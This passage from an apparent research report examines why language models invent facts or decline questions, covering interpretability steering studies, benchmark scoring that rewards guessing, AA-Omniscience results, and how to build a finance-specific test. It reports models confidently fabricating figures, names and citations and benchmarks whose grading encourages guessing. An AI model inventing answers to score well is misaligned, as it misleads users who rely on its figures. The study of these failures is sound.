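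They then examined the model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes as it reads, at the end of each name. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits this state into many features, each a direction in the space of possible states. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the same features worked for all four types of name. For example, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The clearest features were in the middle layers of the network.

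To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model on 100 questions about unknown names, adding a feature's direction to its internal state as it processed each question. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline almost every question. It also weakened the parts of the network that fetch facts about a name. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player it had otherwise declined to discuss. When the researchers altered the model's weights to stop it using the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply.

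The experiment is good evidence that an "unknown" signal helps trigger refusals in this model, but weaker evidence that a "known" signal causes wrong answers. The steering was also strong, about twice the size of the internal state, and the effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

If the signal works this way, it could explain the revenue results. Recognition depends on the name, so a famous company's name could prompt an answer even to a question about one of its less-quoted figures. The riskiest questions would then be about obscure details of famous companies. This is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues left out names that a model knew very little about, and Shah and colleagues asked only about revenue.

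Researchers at Anthropic later found a similar mechanism in their model Claude. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default, but "known entity" circuits could override the refusal, sometimes wrongly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes this work as confirming, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, what Ferrando and colleagues had found.

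Kazei's own tests show that a model may also decline for reasons unrelated to the name. Of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model from Alibaba, got 235 right, got 402 wrong and declined 147. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training cutoff. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. For instance, it confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Nearly all the questions about later events mentioned a year, and Kazei concludes that the date, rather than uncertainty about the answer, prompted the refusals. A model like this might refuse to give a company's latest revenue but make up the figure for 2009. Larger models may behave differently, since those in the revenue study more often gave no figure for older years.

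Kazei also steered Qwen towards refusal, which made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals. Only about a third of these responses became refusals, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its internal state, worked equally well. Steering away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers but left right answers intact. The signal therefore seems to control how a response begins without changing what the model knows.

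A model can also fail to use information in its internal state. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small Gemma 2 model about real places and people and about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". They could perfectly separate the invented names from the real ones using the model's internal state, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of 100 questions about invented names. Refusals did not increase when the researchers multiplied the strength of a feature that was active on unrecognised names by up to 50. Steering the model with the average difference in internal state between the two groups of questions even made it invent more.

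This seems to contradict Ferrando and colleagues, who got the same model to refuse almost every time. The results may differ because the two teams used different features, and Galeone and colleagues took theirs from a much later layer. Galeone and colleagues did increase refusals by steering the model in a direction partway between the one that detects invented names and one that favours the opening words of a refusal. On two groups of new questions, the model then declined 73% and 60% of those about invented names, and wrongly declined 1.8% of those about real ones. Recognition is therefore plausibly part of the explanation, but it does not determine the response by itself.

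The link between recognition and refusal also varies between models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of how well models recognise names, found high refusal rates for little-recognised groups of names and near-zero rates for widely recognised ones. Some models, however, wrote a confident-looking biography for every name.

### Why some models guess more than others

Two models with similar knowledge can give very different numbers of wrong answers. *KGHaluBench* picks subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompts models for a short overview of each that includes three particular details. Grading first compares each response with a description of the subject and sorts the response into one of three classes.

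| Model | Matches the description | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.80% | 30.00% | 31.20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.80% | 58.67% | 2.53% |

The equal figures in the first column suggest that the models recognised about the same number of subjects. Their error rates on the details at the second stage were also both 52%. Gemma produced nearly twice as many hallucinations as Llama mainly because it almost never declined. The comparison is imperfect because a response can match the description and still contain false details, and Llama may have known something about the subjects it declined.

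Models from a single company can differ as much. In the same test, GPT-4.1 declined fewer than 1% of questions, GPT-5 about 10% and GPT-5-mini about 50%. A user therefore cannot use a model's maker or general ability to predict how readily it will guess.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that admits uncertainty, so developers who train and select models to do well on these benchmarks will tend to favour guessing.

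Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The researchers think that separate hallucination tests will change little while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Search tools do not remove the incentive, because the benchmarks still reward guessing when the search finds nothing useful. As a remedy, the researchers propose a scoring rule that penalises errors.

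The arithmetic is sound, but the paper does not compare models trained under different grading rules, so it does not show how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. The large differences between models in *KGHaluBench* suggest that developers have considerable freedom over how much their models guess. Kazei notes, for example, that Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. That may help explain Llama's lower hallucination rate, although Ferrando and colleagues say that Google also trained Gemma 2 on examples of refusals.

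The argument also does not explain why models guess more about some names than others. Under this kind of grading, a model should guess about everything, including companies it does not recognise. Whether the model recognises a name could account for the difference. Training on examples of refusals may teach it to decline when a name is unfamiliar, while the benchmarks reward it for answering everything else.

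A model may still guess when told to answer only if it knows. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### When a famous name makes a question easier

The conclusion that fame misleads models is too simple. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. In an example from the paper, the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description says that the physicist did not formulate the theory of special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model might choose Einstein because it strongly associates him with relativity.

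The researchers tested models from four companies, each at two levels of reasoning. With only the names and the description, the models chose wrongly in 2.50% to 37.23% of cases. When the researchers supplied profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate was 3.38%. Gemini had the lowest error rates, but it also helped write the questions, so its results are hard to compare with the others.

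In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. The researchers measured fame by the length, views and external links of a scientist's Wikipedia page. GPT-5.2, at its higher reasoning level, chose wrongly in 8.20% of cases when the wrong scientist was the more famous and in 13.52% of the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its lower level, the figures were 17.40% and 34.19%. One likely reason is that the deciding fact concerns the wrong scientist, and a model can rule out a famous person more easily because it knows more facts about them.

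This does not contradict the revenue study, because the scientist questions require a choice between two names. They test whether a model can use what it knows, but not whether it declines to answer when it knows nothing. More coverage should help a model use what it knows, even if it also makes the model less likely to decline.

Many of the errors occurred even though the model knew the deciding facts. When the researchers asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, Claude, at the lower reasoning level, answered both questions correctly for 76.34% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. These mistakes made up about 61% of its errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association between a name and an attribute, such as an award or an institution, can override the fact that should decide the answer. A model might similarly know which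 of two banks received a government rescue and still confuse them in a question that describes both. Higher reasoning levels cut Claude's error rate from 23.90% to 6.22%, but made almost no difference for GPT-5.2 and slightly increased Gemini's errors.

### Invented names as a substitute for rare ones

Asking about something that does not exist directly tests whether a model will answer without knowledge, because the only right answer is that the thing does not exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 terms and names for nonexistent things by recombining parts of real ones. Examples include the disease "hemophilia lymphoma", the legal term "reversion nullius" and the "Delta Air train crash". They discarded anything that appeared in a collection of web pages, books and papers containing more than 2 trillion tokens (the words and word pieces that models process).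 Another model judged whether each response declined to answer, and those that did not decline counted as hallucinations.

The models hallucinated more often when asked what something meant than when asked whether it existed. Across six widely used small models, the average hallucination rate was 33.4% for questions about meaning and 16.2% for questions about existence. On a subset of invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 35% for meaning and 3% for existence. Asking what something means assumes that it exists. A question about a company's revenue in 2019 similarly assumes that the company existed and had revenue that year, so a model might answer it even if it would have expressed doubt when asked directly about the company.

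Hallucination rates again differed widely between models. Over the whole benchmark, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated in 73.3% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. Larger models did not always hallucinate less. When asked what invented terms meant, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 made up an answer in 26% of cases and the 70-billion-parameter version in 51%. Specialised models gave mixed results on invented terms from their own fields. MedGemma, a medical model, made up an answer in 47% of cases, compared with 90% for the general model it came from. But the legal model SaulLM did so in 90% of cases, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

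Invented names are useful only if models respond to them as they do to real but rare ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models declined questions about invented, rare and common concepts. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare concepts and 0.322 with the rate for common ones. This supports using invented names as a rough substitute for rare ones. Someone assessing a model for finance could ask it for the revenue of plausible but non-existent companies to get an early indication of how it will respond to questions about obscure real ones.

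However, the models that most often declined questions about invented names in this test also tended to decline more questions about common concepts, so some of their apparent caution was a general reluctance to answer. Jung and Gonen also examined 64 of the refusals by hand and found that 17% contained false or invented statements about related subjects.

### Why the type of fact matters

A model may invent an answer to one question about a company it does not know and decline to answer another. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* by asking four small models for 15 types of fact, such as the country of a landmark or the chief executive of a company, with about 200 invented subjects for each type. A model answered that the chief executive of Dalete Systems, an invented company, was "Golan Vekstein".

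Lu and colleagues suspected that models invent answers more readily when a simple general rule leads from the subject to the right kind of answer. To measure this, they fitted a linear formula for each type of fact:

predicted answer = W × subject + b

Here the subject and the answer are lists of numbers taken from inside the model, W is a table of weights, and b is a fixed adjustment. The researchers fitted the formula to three quarters of a set of real examples and tested it on the rest. The linearity score is how much closer the formula's prediction is to the right answer than the subject is. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. In the paper's examples, the country of a landmark scores 0.94 and the chief executive of a company scores 0.62.

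The higher the score, the more often models invented an answer instead of declining. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models, and it was also positive in two larger models. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 15 types of fact, and the researchers did not alter the models to test whether linearity causes the behaviour. Another possible explanation is that some questions have a few common answers that are easy to guess. The researchers' checks suggest that linearity matters beyond this, but the checks could not fully separate the two effects.

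When the models answered questions about real subjects, they were more accurate on the types of fact with high scores. Their wrong answers on these types were also more often of the right kind, such as a real country but not the correct one. If the pattern holds in finance, a model should be more likely to name an obscure manufacturer's home country than its chief executive. A wrong country would also be harder to notice, because the country exists, whereas a search for the executive may find no such person.

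## Reading published error rates for different fields

Published benchmarks offer a quick check on how much a model knows about a field and how often it guesses. Comparing hallucination rates between fields is usually unsafe, because the rates tend to come from different questions, graders and even formulas. If a model has a published rate of 60% in finance and 20% in general knowledge, it may not be three times as likely to be wrong about finance. AA-Omniscience avoids some of these problems by testing several professional fields in the same way, and its developers have published enough detail to show which problems remain.

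### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The first version of their benchmark had 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. They chose domains where people increasingly use language models and need exact facts. The six domains account for 44% of American wages.

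OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the weak ones, with some human review. Each question had to have one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number, and had to make sense without the source. One draft question called for the case that had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases had, so the final version specified one that the Privy Council, a court of appeal in London, decided in 2020. GPT-5 removed a question about how much copper a mine would produce at a certain copper price because it was too ambiguous to repair.

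Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer. They tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. A model that scores 40% on this benchmark would therefore not necessarily get 60% of an accountant's everyday questions wrong.

The models had no documents or search tools. Their instructions were to give only the answer and to make it clear if they did not know, since this was better than a wrong answer. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each response. Jackson and colleagues picked it because its grades agreed with human grades more closely than three other models' grades did. One question asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer was 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader was supposed to accept "24.8", mark "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect,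 and treat an admission of uncertainty as not attempted.

The main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100:

index = 100 × (R − W) / (R + P + W + D)

R, P, W and D are the numbers of right, partly correct, wrong and declined answers. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right one raises it, so a guess with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if p is above 50%, whereas any guess raises it on a benchmark that just counts right answers. The instructions do not mention this threshold, so each model has to set its own.

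A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower the chance of being right needed to justify a guess to one in three. Even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

### The results from November 2025

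Only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The table shows four of the models, all since superseded. The first two columns of figures come from Jackson and colleagues, and the others are calculated from those two, without counting partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate among misses | Share wrong | Error rate when answering | Right minus wrong |
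|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | +5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate among misses of any model in the test. It also gave the fewest wrong answers of these four, but only because it answered so few questions. When it answered, it was wrong more often than right. It was also wrong slightly more often than GPT-5, whose published hallucination rate was three times as high. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Haiku may suit a system that passes unanswered questions to a search tool. It would be a poor choice for someone who planned to trust its answers to hard questions.

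Published hallucination rates are easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a model had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which it describes as a share of total answers. That can't be right, because the two figures add up to 142%. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so the model gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

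No model led in every domain. GPT-5.1 had the highest index in business, Claude 4.1 Opus in law, software engineering and the humanities, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models also had strengths. Grok 4 Fast, for example, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in the science domain. This is good evidence that a model's overall rank can mislead someone who needs the model for one field.

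Jackson and colleagues colour the domain scores from green for the best model in each domain to red for the worst, so the colours do not show which field is hardest. A model could be green in law and red in business and still give more wrong answers about law, if every model did badly on the law questions. The business domain is also broader than finance, so GPT-5.1's lead there is weak evidence of its knowledge of company accounts. That lead also needs caution because, as Jackson and colleagues warn, using GPT-5 to write the questions might favour models from the same family.

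General ability was a poor guide to reliability. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on that index but poorly on the Omniscience Index because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranked well below the leaders on general tasks, did better on the Omniscience Index than several more capable models. Among models whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to be more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less.

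That comparison would be harder to repeat today. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the Intelligence Index has included AA-Omniscience since January 2026. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate among misses makes up another 5%. The two rankings should therefore agree somewhat more, because one is now part of the other. The index can also rise because a model declines to answer more often. If a model cut its hallucination rate from 50% to 4% with no change in accuracy, its index would rise by 2.3 points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations, and places it one point ahead of the next model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

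### New questions, new graders and current scores

Scores have risen a great deal since then, but Artificial Analysis has also changed the test.

| Date | Questions | Grader | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6,000 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| June 2026 | 6,000 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Fable 5, 40 |
| September 2026 | 6,000 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| Start of November 2026 | 3,000, revised | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

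The rise from 4.8 to 40 is far too large to be explained by a new grader. When it announced Fable 5's score, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the model's seven-point lead over the previous best mainly to higher accuracy. Part of the score comes from another model, though, because Anthropic's service can pass messages flagged by its safety system to Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. In a field where many questions trigger the safety system, a published score could combine the results of two models.

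The grader changed again in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted a slight increase in scores across its general index and attributed this to more robust grading. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5 scored 40 in June and about 43 in September, calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis (2026) quoted. The questions had not changed, so the new grader is the most likely reason for the increase, although a difference in how the safety system handled the questions could also have contributed.

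The September figures also show how an index can hide a change in behaviour. Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate among misses was also higher, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions, compared with 22.0% for Fable 5. For every thousand questions, the newer model gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, and the index stayed the same.

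In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, corrected ambiguous questions, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, and the company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Fable 5.1 is an exception. It scored 43 on the old version, according to Jackson and colleagues, and 46 on the new one. A reader who saw these scores without the version numbers could mistake the difference for an improvement in the model.

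At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index, now called the net score, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. These rankings go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* records that Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 later that month.

A difference of two points is also close to what chance could produce. Each question contributes +1, 0 or −1 to the net score, so the variance per question is

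(share right + share wrong) − (share right − share wrong)²

For Fable 5.1, the variance of the score per question is 0.90 − 0.46², or about 0.69. With 3,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way. If the questions were spread evenly over the six domains, the margin for one domain would be about 7 points. A direct comparison between models can be more precise because they answer the same questions.

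The scores also show that two models can have the same net score but very different rates of wrong answers. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate among misses, at 4%. Its net score was not in the top three, so its accuracy cannot have been much above 48%. At exactly 48%, it would have matched Fable 5.1's net score while answering only 2% of the questions incorrectly.

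Suppose an analyst asks each model a thousand questions of this difficulty. The first model would give about 680 right answers and 220 wrong ones, and the second about 480 right and 20 wrong. Their net scores are equal because the score weights the harm of a wrong answer the same as the benefit of a right one. If an unnoticed wrong figure does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the first model is worse than having no model (680 − 5 × 220 = −420), while the second is still useful (480 − 5 × 20 = 380). An analyst who would carefully check every figure anyway might prefer the first.

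A model can have a very low hallucination rate even if it knows very little, as long as it declines nearly every question it cannot answer. On the old questions, the lowest rate in September was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Why rates differ between datasets

Most people who compare error rates for two fields want to know how well the model covers each one. The rates can also differ because of how the testers selected the questions, what form the answers take, how close a number must be to count as correct, who grades the answers, whether the model may decline to answer, and whether it can search. Any of these can change the rate even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

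Question selection probably matters most for benchmarks that aim to be difficult. Suppose a model would get 5% of ordinary tax questions wrong and 20% of ordinary medical ones. If the testers keep only questions that leading models often miss, the error rate might be close to 60% in both fields, hiding the difference. If they filter only the tax questions, tax will look much worse than medicine. Even a uniform filter like the one in AA-Omniscience therefore makes it hard to compare fields. That benchmark's questions are also all in English, and many of its sources are American or British, so a model that scores well in law or business may be less reliable on Polish insolvency rules or Indian tax.

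Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice tests. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will get about 55% right with four options, 46% with ten, and barely more than 40% if it has to write the answer itself. Artificial Analysis has used tests with four options and with ten, so comparing two multiple-choice benchmarks can also be misleading. Multiple-choice tests also rarely include "I don't know" as an option.

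Longer answers have more places to make a mistake. If each statement in a memo has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, a memo with 50 statements has a 39% chance of containing at least one error. In Artificial Analysis' legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, models produce whole legal documents, and any document with a material hallucination gets no credit. Failure rates from such a test can't be compared directly with error rates for single facts.

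Rules for grading numbers affect error rates more in finance than in most fields, and they hardly matter in fields where most answers are names. Under Shah and colleagues' 10% tolerance, an answer of $100 million would count as right for a company with revenue of $104 million. The first version of AA-Omniscience required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so the same answer would fail. Its grading instructions are also inconsistent about extra digits. In its examples, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28.

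Graders make mistakes too, and a language model used as a grader may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. Fable 5 apparently gained three points over the summer, which is more than the two-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in November. A new grader could therefore change the order of closely ranked models if the company used it on only some of them. This matters most in comparisons between two papers that used different graders, because readers can't tell how large the effect is.

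Allowing a model to decline questions can change its error rate more than any of these factors. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If the instructions encourage it to admit ignorance, it might decline 30 of the other 40 and get 10 wrong. If they demand an answer, it could get nearly all 40 wrong. The effect may also vary by field under the same instructions. For example, developers sometimes train models to be cautious about medical or legal advice, and a model that declines more health questions will get a smaller share of them wrong without knowing any more medicine.

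Access to search changes what a test measures, from what the model remembers to what it can find and read correctly. AA-Omniscience allows no tools, so its error rates do not apply directly to an assistant that looks up filings. Some field scores mix both kinds of task. Artificial Analysis' *Índices* describes a Finance & Accounting Index that combines business knowledge, reasoning, tool use, long-document analysis and avoidance of hallucinations. Two models with the same finance score could therefore have different weaknesses, and an analyst who wants to know how well a model recalls facts needs the separate results.

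### Two large gaps between datasets

HalluScan, a hallucination benchmark, reports hallucination rates of 93% on its scientific questions and 2.5% on its commonsense ones. Training data could explain some of the gap, since everyday facts appear throughout web text and most scientific findings do not. But these rates don't show that models are 37 times less reliable in science. The 2.5% is easier to interpret. Even with only two options per question, random guessing would get 50% wrong, so the models must have known most of the answers unless they declined to answer many of the questions.

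An error rate of 93% could mean that the models lacked nearly all the knowledge the questions tested, that the grader accepted only a narrow range of wordings, or that the questions required details no reasonable answer would include. Reading 20 or 30 of the rejected answers would usually show which explanation is right. If many of them look acceptable to a scientist, the rate reflects the grading more than the models' scientific knowledge.

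A comparison of models using software tools is more informative because it covers two models on the same material. Llama 3.1 8B made errors on 61.3% of the finance items and 21.7% of the general ones, while a small Qwen model showed no such gap. This suggests that the finance items were not simply harder for every model, since that should have produced a gap in both.

The most likely explanation is that the two models differed in familiarity with either finance or the formats that the finance tools required. That difference may come from how well the training data covered finance or from later training in tool use. Two small models are not enough to separate these explanations, and an error with a tool is often a badly formed request rather than a false belief about a company. Still, the result is a good reason to test the model one intends to use, because a gap between finance and general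 questions in one model may not exist in another of similar size.

### Fabricated references as a test of coverage

Academic citations can be compared more closely across fields, because references have much the same form everywhere and the cited work either exists or does not. A 2026 audit of references written by language models found that the share that were fabricated ranged from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. The audit attributes the difference to coverage.

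The order of the fields fits that explanation. Researchers in AI put most of their papers online for free, and other papers, code pages and blog posts repeat the titles. Much of structural engineering's literature is in paid journals, conference volumes and technical standards. The result also agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' findings on trivia and with the errors about little-cited court cases.

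The gap may also arise because the checkers fail to find some real references. Databases tend to cover AI papers better than old engineering reports, so a real but obscure reference could be counted as fabricated. To explain the whole gap, the checkers would have had to miss about 32% of the real engineering references and none of the real AI ones. (If 26.6% were fabricated in both fields, 73.4% of the engineering references would be real, but the checkers would have found only 49.9% of the total.) An error that large is unlikely in a careful audit, though a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

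Differences in the requests could matter more. If the engineering topics were narrower, fewer real papers would fit them, and a model asked for ten references might run out after four. Asking for recent papers would cause the same problem in any field where few had appeared before the model's training ended. A model may also decline more readily in one field than another, which would change the share of fabricated references even if it could produce real ones equally well in both.

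Even in AI, more than a quarter of the references were fabricated, though probably few academic fields are covered better on the web. So good coverage of a field does not ensure good coverage of each paper in it. Models could also invent references in any field because of their limited capacity and tendency to guess.

The audit therefore moderately supports the idea that coverage affects how fields rank, but gives much weaker support to the idea that coverage explains the full difference of 23.5 percentage points. A test within a single field would give better evidence, because the choice of topics and databases would matter much less. It could check, for example, whether models reproduce an engineering paper more reliably the more often its title appears in an open collection of web text. The audit also does not provide a rate for finance. A company's revenue has no title or list of authors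 to search for, so an invented figure is harder to disprove by searching than an invented paper.

### Questions to ask about a published rate

A reader can usually answer most of these questions from the benchmark's description and grading instructions. If several remain unanswered, the error rate may still help rank models on that test, but it is not an estimate of how often a model will be wrong in professional use.

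- **What is the rate a share of?** If a benchmark gives accuracy and a hallucination rate among misses, the share wrong is the rate multiplied by (100% − accuracy). If it gives the rate without the accuracy, nobody can tell how many wrong answers to expect.
- **How many questions did the model decline, and did the instructions allow it?** A rate from a test that forces an answer is likely to be too high for an assistant that may say it does not know.
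- **Where did the questions come from, and did anyone remove the easy ones?** A set that models helped to filter is good for comparing models but says little about ordinary work.
- **How many questions concern the field?** The 95% margin of error for a share is at most about 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. That is 4.5 percentage points for 500 questions and 27 for 14, which is about the number per topic in the first public sample of AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues advise against using that sample to judge a single domain.
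- **What counts as right?** For finance, this includes the tolerance for numbers, the treatment of units and the financial year that the question means.
- **Who graded the answers, and did people check a sample?** A rate from one grader should not be set against a rate from another unless someone has run both on the same answers.
- **Did the model have documents or search?** The answer should match the way the user will work.
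- **Which model, which settings and which version of the test?** The name alone is not enough, because the level of reasoning, a fallback to another model or a revised set of questions can each change the score.
- **Do the questions resemble the user's own?** A business score based on management theory and marketing terms cannot show whether a model knows the lease obligations of a small manufacturer.

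## Building a test for one field

Published benchmarks rarely match the questions a particular team will ask, so a team that wants to rely on a model usually has to build its own test. A few hundred questions can give a usable estimate of the model's error rate if they resemble the team's real work and have reliable answers.

### Collect the questions users will ask

The best source of test questions is a record of what people in the field already ask, such as search logs or emails to a research desk. If there is no record, a few future users can write down everything they look up over two weeks. The tester should also note how often each kind of question comes up, because the overall error rate depends on how common each kind is.

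Testers often make the mistake of choosing questions because they are easy to check. Someone with a database of company accounts can produce 10,000 revenue questions in an afternoon, but if users mostly ask about loan conditions, the results will be poor evidence of how well the model will answer their questions. Another mistake is to mix questions that users will ask without attaching a document with questions about a filing they will attach. These need separate tests, because a model that recalls few facts can still answer accurately from a filing.

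### Divide the questions by likely coverage

The next step is to sort the questions into strata, which are groups that share a feature likely to affect coverage. In finance, the obvious features are company size, year, country and type of fact.

A test may need to group questions by more than one feature. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the month-end share prices of American companies in five size groups. For 1990 to September 2023, its average error was 24.7% for the smallest companies and 11.3% for the largest. From 2014 on, the errors were 15.2% and 3.2%. Grouping the questions by size alone would have hidden the large effect of the year.

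Over the whole period, GPT-4o gave no price in about 36% of cases for the smallest companies and 19% for the largest, although these counts include some missing data. From 2014 on, it gave a price nearly every time, even for the smallest companies, but its prices for those companies were still off by 15% on average. Testers most need to find strata like this, where a model almost always answers but is often wrong.

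Using every feature at once takes too many questions. Three company sizes, three periods, three countries and four types of fact make 108 combinations, and 50 questions for each would come to 5,400. A more practical design builds the strata from the one or two features that probably matter most and spreads the others evenly within each stratum. The features defining the strata should also be ones a user can see before asking, such as market value, so that the user knows which error rate applies.

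### Estimate the coverage of each stratum

A tester can estimate coverage by searching an open collection of training text, measuring popularity, or testing whether models recognise a name.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search of an open text collection | How many documents contain both the company and the figure | The model's own training text may differ, and numbers appear in many formats |
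| Popularity, such as market value or page views | How much attention the company gets | It does not measure how often a particular figure appears |
| Recognition test | Whether models know anything specific about the company | A model may know the company but not its accounts |

A text search comes closest to what the tester wants to know but takes the most work. Popularity measures are quick but can be misleading. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compares several of them with NameRank, a recognition score based on 36 models and 4,685 names of people, companies, software tools and other things.

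To calculate a NameRank, the researchers give each of 36 models a name and a short description, and ask it to say what it knows or reply "unknown". Another model then judges whether the response contains at least one true and specific fact that nobody could guess from the description. If Ethan Allen is described as an American furniture maker, a model would fail by saying only that it sells sofas, but would pass by saying that its headquarters are in Danbury, Connecticut. The score is the share of models that pass. Invented people and products scored 0.02 or less, so lucky guesses have little effect.

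Among 603 researchers, citation counts and similar measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in NameRank. A website that tracked American visa appointments had nearly a million users at its peak but scored 0.39, below some software tools with far smaller audiences. Its users had told others what the site did more often than they had mentioned its name. Something similar could happen to a large manufacturer that sells its goods under other companies' brands. For 258 news events, peak Wikipedia page views predicted recognition much better than how long the interest lasted. If that holds for companies, peak page views may be a better guide than average page views, but the study did not test this.

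Asking a model how well it knows a company is no substitute for testing it. When models compared pairs of names and chose the one they knew better, their combined ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the NameRank order. But among names a model demonstrably knew, its own ranking had almost no correlation with its performance. Its choices reflected how famous the names were in general.

The name explained 56% of the variation in the judge's verdicts and the model only 9%, which suggests that testers can use the same strata for several models. The scores depend on the wording of the prompt and tend to rise with newer models, so testers should compare only scores from the same run. A recognition test also leaves out the companies' accounts. A sensible compromise is to sort companies by market value or recognition, then search an open text collection for a sample of the figures to check that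 coverage differs between the strata.

### Let specialists write and check the answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that specialists should help build a test from the start, because people outside a field do not know which aspects of it the test should cover. An accountant, for instance, would think to ask whether a company's debt includes its leases.

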